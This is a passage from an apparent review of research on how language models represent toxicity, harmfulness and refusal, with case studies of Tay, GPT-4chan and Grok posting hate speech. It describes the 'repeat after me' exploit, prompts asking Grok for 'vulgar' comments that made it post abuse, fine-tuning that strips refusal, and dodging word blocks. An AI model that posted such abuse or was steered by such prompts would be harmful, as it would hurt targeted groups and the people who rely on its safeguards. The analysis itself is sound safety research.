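Researchers can also find a direction without a probe, by subtracting the average activations for harmless texts from those for toxic ones. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

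A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but that information may not affect the model's output. To test for a causal effect, researchers change the activations along the direction while the model generates text, as some decoding-time methods do, and check whether the output changes. A clear change shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that a particular kind of training works through it.

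### How preference training changed GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that produce toxic text. They concentrated on the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in each layer, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the activations:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each term in the sum is a neuron. Its vector $v_i$ makes some words more probable and others less. The strength of this effect depends on $m_i$, which is high when the current activations match another fixed vector, $k_i$. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 4,096 such neurons each, or 98,304 in all.

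The team trained a probe on 561,808 comments from Jigsaw's public competition. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly, although accuracy is a weak measure if few of the comments were toxic. The team then picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons made swearwords and slurs more likely, while one did the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

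To test whether these vectors affect what GPT-2 writes, the team subtracted them from its last layer while it continued 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's vector lowered it to 0.305, so the directions have a causal effect on toxicity. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

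Next, the team detoxified GPT-2 with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. For a harmless continuation $y_+$ and a toxic one $y_-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model. The loss starts at 0.69, when the two models are identical. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the harmless continuation and halving the probability of the toxic one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

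DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but hardly changed GPT-2's weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic neurons' own vectors were practically unchanged. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, which lowered the toxic neurons' activation, $m_i$, on the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to write toxic text was "not removed, but rather bypassed".

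They also made seven of the toxic neurons in the trained model respond more strongly. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, with no increase in perplexity. This is good causal evidence that the model's ability to produce toxic text survived the training, but weaker evidence about how DPO had reduced toxicity, because strengthening a few toxic neurons could make a model abusive however its toxicity had been reduced.

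Lee and colleagues also used the probe to steer GPT-2 towards abusive text when they generated the toxic half of the training pairs. The two texts in each pair therefore differed in exactly what the probe measures, so DPO on human judgements might change a model in other ways. They added Llama 2 7B in the conference version of the paper.

### The reply

Mayne, Yang and colleagues switched off the most toxic neurons and found that this accounted for only 31.8% of DPO's reduction in toxicity (*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, 2024). They argue that DPO also strengthens "anti-toxic" neurons, whose vectors point away from the toxic direction. The same researchers, with Lee, later expanded the study to four base models (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, 2025).

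The expanded study uses activation patching. The team set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, left the others alone and measured toxicity again. This measures how much of DPO's effect comes from the selected neurons. The table gives average Detoxify scores on the same 1,199 prompts.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
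|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The last column covers the neurons whose contribution to the toxic direction fell during DPO, which are 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons. Patching these reproduced most of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma, and had a larger effect than DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral.

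Yang and colleagues divide these neurons into four groups, according to whether each one points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before training. Any neuron that reduced the toxic direction has to fall into one of these groups, so the division is less of a discovery than it may seem. Patching all four groups keeps every change that helped and discards every change that hurt, which is probably why patching beat DPO in two of the models. The patched models did slightly worse at reproducing Wikipedia text.

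A better test of the explanation uses no knowledge of what DPO did. The team adjusted 55% of the neurons in each model by 1%, weakening the toxic ones and strengthening the anti-toxic ones. Toxicity fell to between 0.125 and 0.241, at least as low as with DPO in every model. Very small changes across a large part of the network are evidently enough to detoxify a model.

The reply corrects the claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons, but its results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' main conclusion. In all four models, the MLP vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original versions after DPO, so the training again changed how strongly the model used the vectors and did little to the vectors themselves.

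### Removing toxic directions from the weights

Preference training may leave a model's means of writing abuse in place, and deleting individual neurons does little to remove them. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the 500 most toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score by 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model, because the remaining neurons can combine to push the activations in the same direction.

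Their own method, GLOSS, removes directions instead of neurons. It runs 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through a model and finds the main directions in which the MLP outputs differ. It keeps the directions that most strongly favour words on a list of profanity and slurs, and merges them into a smaller set $v_1,\dots,v_r$ at right angles to one another. These span what the paper calls a global toxic subspace. GLOSS then edits the weights $W$ that produce the MLP's output:

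$$W_{\text{clean}}=\Big(I-\sum_{j=1}^{r}v_jv_j^{\top}\Big)W$$

The edit removes the part of the MLP's output that lies along the chosen directions. If an MLP added the vector (3, 4) and the toxic direction were (1, 0), the edited MLP would add (0, 4). The change is permanent and needs no further training.

Duan and colleagues tested GLOSS on six base models, four of which are shown in the table. The toxicity figures are again Detoxify scores on the 1,199 difficult prompts, but for continuations of only ten tokens. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

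| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, GLOSS | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.253 | 10.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.214 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 15.8 | 17.4 |

The other two models, Qwen3 4B and GPT-J 6B, scored 0.262 and 0.283 after the edit. On English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, toxicity fell further, for example from 0.614 to 0.134 for Qwen3 8B.

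Fluency, which the study measures by how little the text repeats itself, fell by 1% for Qwen3 8B and 9% for Gemma. A separate measure compares the model's text about a subject with the Wikipedia article on it. Qwen3 14B's score on this measure fell by 22%, more than its small rise in perplexity would suggest.

In a control experiment, removing the same number of random directions left toxicity almost unchanged and raised perplexity. This is evidence that toxicity fell because of the particular directions removed, not because of general damage to the model.

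GLOSS still left roughly half of the original toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, so it hasn't eliminated whatever produces toxic text. It edits only the MLPs, and it skips the earliest layers because editing them badly damaged the models' language. It selects directions with a list of offensive words, and its results are scored with Detoxify, which is highly sensitive to profanity. Politely worded contempt could therefore survive the edit and go unnoticed in the test.

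The edit also had little advantage over a much simpler method, in which the model checked its own output, tried again if the text was toxic, and withheld the text if it was still toxic. The simpler method gave toxicity scores between 0.242 and 0.276 for the four models in the table, with almost no change in perplexity.

### Harmfulness and refusal in chat models

Earlier research traced refusal in chat models to a low-dimensional feature of their activations, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages. Later studies found that several directions are involved. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for different kinds of prompt that a model should decline, and changes the activations along each. The paper presents these interventions as tests of whether the directions are relevant, not as proof that refusal depends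 on them.

Chat models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as not knowing the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares safety refusals with refusals due to missing knowledge in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of refused prompt were less alike than those for the matched control prompts. The two kinds of refusal could still share a direction, since activations also reflect a prompt's subject and other properties.

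A refusal direction could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to decline it, or a mixture of both. Most examples can't distinguish these possibilities, because chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

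A chat model receives a request followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The team recorded the activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these fixed tokens. At each position, they calculated the average activations $\mu$ for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then measured which average an exception $h$ was closer to:

$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{\text{refused harmful}})-\cos(h,\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

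A positive score means the request looks more like a refused harmful one. At the end of the request, harmful requests mostly scored positive even when the model accepted them, and harmless ones scored negative even when it refused them. At the last fixed token, the scores instead followed the model's decision. In Llama 2, this change appeared only in the later layers.

These results are correlational. The second is not very surprising, because the model computes the first token of its answer from the activations at that position. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so their activations may reflect differences in style and subject as well as harm. But the refused harmless requests came from *XSTest*, whose questions sound dangerous. Their activations still resembled those of harmless requests, which suggests that alarming words alone don't explain the difference.

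To test causation, Zhao and colleagues subtracted average activations to get a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the last fixed token. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those of accepted requests averaged −0.14.

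Adding either direction to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between the two directions. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

The team therefore reversed the link between harm and refusal by asking the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. The correct answer for a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room is "No". When the team added the harmfulness direction, the answer began to change to "Certainly", but it generally stayed "No" when they added the refusal direction.

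The harmfulness direction made a model decline in the ordinary test and answer "Certainly" in the reversed one. A direction that only favoured negative or affirmative words couldn't do both. The refusal direction left the answer "No" unchanged in the reversed test. This is weaker evidence by itself, because "No" was already the right answer and a direction with no effect would have given the same result. But the refusal direction had caused refusals in the ordinary test. Together, the experiments are good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are at least partly separate in these three models.

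The study also used the score at the end of the request as a safety classifier. The classifier recognised 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. The models' internal scores for these requests indicated harm on average, but many individual scores did not. The classifier did better on harmless requests that the models had refused, classifying 79% to 100% correctly, compared with 50% to 84% for Llama Guard 3.

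When Zhao and colleagues further trained the models to accept harmful requests, the models' answers changed but the harmfulness score stayed almost the same. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that DPO changed GPT-2's output but left its toxic neurons in place. In both cases, fairly brief training changed how the model used information more than it changed the information itself.

### One representation or several

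Chat models probably represent toxic wording, harmful requests and refusal separately. The evidence for separating harmfulness from refusal comes from causal experiments, but only on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each of these representations may also have several parts. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between types of risk than the refusal direction did.

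Toxicity seems to have several parts. When Lee and colleagues broke their 128 toxic vectors down into main components, one was associated with insults and others with sexual words. Yang and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that pointed towards toxicity along one such component and away from it along another.

The toxicity directions also seem to capture wording more than harm. Yang and colleagues built one from ten words by subtracting the average vector for words such as "hello", "thanks" and "peace" from the average for five swearwords and insults. Nudging the same share of neurons according to this direction reduced toxicity to between 0.239 and 0.318, nearly as low as with the direction from the probe. A polite request for help with fraud contains no swearwords or insults, so there is little reason to expect such a direction to detect it.

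How toxic wording relates to harmfulness and refusal is much less certain, because the toxicity studies used base models continuing web text, while Zhao and colleagues used chat models answering requests. Researchers can't compare a direction in GPT-2 with one in Llama 2, because each model represents information differently in its activations.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked chat models to rewrite hate speech politely, a legitimate task that they sometimes refused. The refused texts mostly had higher toxicity scores than the collection's average. This behavioural evidence is only a correlation, and it has at least two possible explanations. The models may have reacted to the offensive words, or the texts with more offensive words may also have expressed more harmful ideas.

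A model can also recognise toxic text and still produce it. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separated toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements almost perfectly (AUC 0.995), yet its own responses to such statements were often toxic. A probe that detects toxicity in a model's input may therefore reveal little about whether its output will be toxic.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) came close to the missing comparison between toxicity and refusal. It used ToxiGen statements to look for a toxicity direction but didn't find a valid one. One candidate made the model's output unintelligible, and another affected its refusals. Toxicity and refusal might overlap in chat models, or ToxiGen's statements might be a poor basis for separating them.

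A proper comparison would measure the toxicity of answers, the model's judgement of harm and its rate of refusal in a single chat model. Researchers could write requests in which rudeness and harm vary independently, such as an insulting request for a bread recipe and a courteous one for help with a scam, and record which ones the model refused. They could calculate a direction for each property at the same layer and token, change the activations along one direction at a time, and measure the effect on all three.

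If the wording direction caused refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm, rude language would lead to refusal independently of that judgement. If it changed both, the model would be treating rudeness as a sign of harm. Repeating the test on the model's base version would show which of these links came from later training.

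## Hate speech from deployed systems

Some chatbots have posted hate speech publicly. Users supplied much of the abuse that Microsoft's Tay posted in 2016, a programmer trained GPT-4chan on a hateful forum in 2022, and faulty instructions apparently led xAI's Grok to echo extremist posts in 2025. Nobody seems to have rerun these systems with an output detector, filtered training data or better refusal training, so we can only infer whether those methods would have helped.

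### Tay and its users

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a young American woman, and shut it down about 16 hours later. By then it had sent racist and antisemitic tweets, some praising Hitler. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

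Some of Tay's tweets simply repeated users' messages, which requires no learning, although Tay is usually described as a bot that learned abuse from its users. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported Microsoft's discovery that anyone could make Tay send out a message by tweeting it with the words "repeat after me". According to eWeek, Tay went from parroting users to producing offensive tweets of its own. It may have learned these from earlier conversations, but the experiments with BlenderBot showed that a hostile message can also draw an offensive reply from a bot that learns nothing.

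A detector on outgoing tweets would probably have stopped the slurs and the cruder insults, though Jigsaw didn't launch its Perspective detector until the following year. Filtering Tay's original training data couldn't have stopped it from repeating a message that a user wrote after the launch. Microsoft would also have had to filter whatever Tay learned from its conversations. Refusal training might have taught a modern chat model to decline, but "repeat after me" is a harmless request in itself, so the model would have to judge the message it was asked to repeat.

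### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, released a video about a model he had deliberately trained on hateful text. He had further trained GPT-J, an open base model, on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynistic views. The data set held more than 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*, an article about the case.

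Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. The Gradient (2022), a magazine about AI, reports that the bots made more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 within 24 hours. Users identified them as bots mainly because they posted so often all over the board.

Kilcher called the project a prank and argued that people on /pol/ expect both bots and foul language. He also asked critics to name any harm his model could do that GPT-2 or GPT-J couldn't. The Gradient replied that a model already trained to produce hate speech saves an abuser work. The reply is persuasive, since GPT-2 wrote toxic text in only about 1.6% of unprompted attempts in tests by Gehman and colleagues. The Gradient also pointed out that researchers had previously used language models to write hate speech, for projects such as ToxiGen, but had not released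 a model trained to produce it.

Nobody knows how many of the 30,000 posts were hateful. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, KCramer described trying the model on four harmless tweets and getting offensive or conspiratorial text three times, and concluded that perhaps 20,000 of the posts were toxic. But three out of four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, or roughly 6,000 posts to nearly all of them. Tweets also differ from the threads the bots replied to.

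In the same discussion, Hugging Face's chief executive called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". The company at first kept the model available because it considered it useful for research, but added a warning and removed the tool that let visitors try it in a browser. It then restricted access and soon disabled the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere. Hundreds of researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* attributes the statement to a campaign led by Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford.

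Output detectors, data filtering and refusal training all depend on an operator who wants to prevent abuse. Kilcher chose the data because it was offensive, and he could have left out any detector. GPT-J had no refusal training, and further training could have undone any it had, as Zhao and colleagues later showed with chat models. 4chan could have run its own detector, but it would also have flagged many posts by people, and the posting rate was a much better sign of a bot. Restricting access to the model was therefore probably the most useful safeguard, but Hugging Face did so only after people had downloaded copies, which it could not recall.

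### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who mention it in posts on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025, it began to call itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it also suggested that people with a certain Jewish surname were typical of anti-white activists, and when users asked what it meant, it answered with antisemitic stereotypes. When asked which historical figure could best "deal with this problem", it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts provoked some of the worst posts, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that other posts contained Nazi references without such prompting.

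xAI apologised and published an unusually detailed explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had changed some code that prepares Grok's input, and the change accidentally added a set of outdated instructions. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours later. The language model itself had not changed.

To find the cause, xAI tested the instructions with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three of the 11 added instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The last two would be unremarkable in most settings, but in a thread full of extremist posts they are in effect instructions to write another one. xAI concluded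 that they had made Grok follow the earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

The explanation fits what researchers had found in other models. Base models tend to continue in the tone of their prompts, InstructGPT became more toxic than GPT-3 when asked for toxic text, and Deshpande and colleagues made ChatGPT far more abusive by changing its system message. Still, only xAI could run the ablations, and its statement includes no figures from them.

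NPR traced the behavior to a different instruction. In an update the weekend before the incident, xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, and it removed that line on 8 July. But The Decoder reported that a slightly stricter version was back in the prompt xAI published after the incident, so the company evidently didn't consider the line itself the main problem. The timing also fits xAI's account better, since the worst posts appeared within hours of the code change, not over the weekend. Both explanations could be true, because the weekend's instruction could have worsened the effect of the outdated ones.

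Two months earlier, in May, Grok had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

### What might have stopped Grok

xAI did test one remedy. It deleted the added instructions, simulated the threads that had triggered the posts, and reported that the problem was gone. Whether anything else would have worked is less clear.

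A toxicity detector would probably have caught some of the posts and missed others. After naming Hitler, Grok added, "He'd spot the pattern and handle it decisively, every damn time." Apart from "damn", the sentence contains no profanity, and its meaning depends on the question Grok was answering. A detector that scores each post by itself has little evidence besides Hitler's name, and one that reacts to the name would also flag history lessons. The detectors in *HateBench* did well on machine-written hate speech, but most of it was blunt. A safety classifier that read the whole thread would have had a better chance of catching the post.

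On 8 July, Grok's official account announced that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which sounds like an output filter. When xAI later listed its fixes, it included more testing and monitoring but did not mention a filter.

Filtering the training data might have made such posts rarer. Grok's training data included posts from X, according to an expert quoted by PBS. But the hateful text that Grok imitated was in the threads, and filtering training data would not have removed it from them. Longpre and colleagues also found that even models trained on strictly filtered data often continued toxic prompts with toxic text.

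Refusal training best fits xAI's own diagnosis, because the added instructions apparently overrode Grok's tendency to refuse. Training Grok to refuse under many system messages, including badly written ones, might have made that tendency more robust. It would have helped less with the posts nobody had asked for, since there was no request to refuse.

### How governments responded

The first official measures dealt mostly with other posts. On 9 July, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the order involved about 50 posts and describes it as the first of its kind in any country. A later order covered Grok's whole account on X, but X had not enforced it when Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported on it.

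Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive remarks about Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, according to Daily Sabah. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation of X that specifically targeted Grok. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, links the investigation to the use of Grok to make nude images of women and children. These measures were not responses to the antisemitic posts. Insulting a president is not hate speech as researchers use the term, so a detector tuned to catch hate speech would not satisfy a court that bans such insults.

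### Cases from 2026

In March 2026, users of X got abuse from Grok by asking for "vulgar" comments and telling it not to hold back. Harris (2026), in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, reported profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism. Grok also blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died, although inquests in 2016 had found that the victims were unlawfully killed.

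The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". It pointed out that chatbots which let users share content fall under the Online Safety Act, which allows the regulator Ofcom to fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Harris reported that X deleted the posts Sky News had flagged. X also began an investigation, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X probes offensive posts by xAI's Grok chatbot* (2026).

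One of Grok's own replies, quoted by MyJoyOnline, also explained its behavior as following prompts "to deliver without added censorship". This is weak evidence about the cause, since a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its behavior without access to how xAI trained or instructed it.

Refusal training is the obvious remedy here, because users openly asked for the abuse. Several chat models refused every open request for abuse in *TriEval*, so current methods can do this. But a policy that covered only hate speech would allow the attacks on Liverpool fans, who are not an identity group in the usual sense. An output detector would probably have caught the profanity but not a civil sentence with the same false claim about Hillsborough. Screening the users' messages looks less promising, because a request to be vulgar about a football club is mild, and Perspective missed nearly all the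 toxic messages in ToxicChat at its usual threshold. Harris found that some requests for "vulgar" comments got no reply, which may mean xAI had blocked certain wording, but users can get around such a block by choosing another word.

In August, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results, gave overtly racist answers about being alone with certain groups of people, according to Tangermann and Christian (2026) in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Advice to avoid a group can be hateful without using rude words, so a toxicity detector could easily miss it.

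### Safety scores and deployed systems

Developers usually publish a new model's safety results in a report called a system card. A hate speech score in a system card typically measures how often the model responds acceptably to prohibited requests. This is closer to a refusal test than to RealToxicityPrompts, which uses half-sentence prompts. The score reflects the model's behavior under the instructions used in the test.

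The July 2025 incident shows why that matters. xAI says it tests each new language model by itself and then again as part of Grok, with Grok's system prompt and attempts to provoke it. The outdated instructions came in later, through code outside the model, so tests run before the change could not have detected their effect. The users' messages changed as well, because people who saw the first posts came to provoke more of them. xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching Grok off. To catch such a failure, a developer has to repeat the tests whenever the instructions change and monitor the replies the system posts.

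### Counting from case reports

News reports can't show how often a deployed system writes hate speech. In its statement, xAI didn't disclose how many replies Grok posted during the 16 hours or how many were hateful. If 1,000 were hateful, the rate would be 5% of 20,000 replies but 0.05% of two million. Journalists could have collected the same screenshots in either case.

Reported cases are also a biased sample. Tay, GPT-4chan and Grok all posted in public, where anyone could see and share their output. When a chatbot insults someone in a private conversation, the insult becomes public only if that person shares it. The number of reports therefore does not show that Grok produces hate speech more often than chatbots used in private, but the reports do show that its safeguards failed more than once.

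Incident databases inherit these gaps and can add errors. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026) describes the March posts about football disasters as racist. In Harris's report, the racist posts were about Islam and Hinduism, and the ones about football disasters were offensive for other reasons. Anyone counting hate speech incidents from such summaries would miscategorize the football posts.
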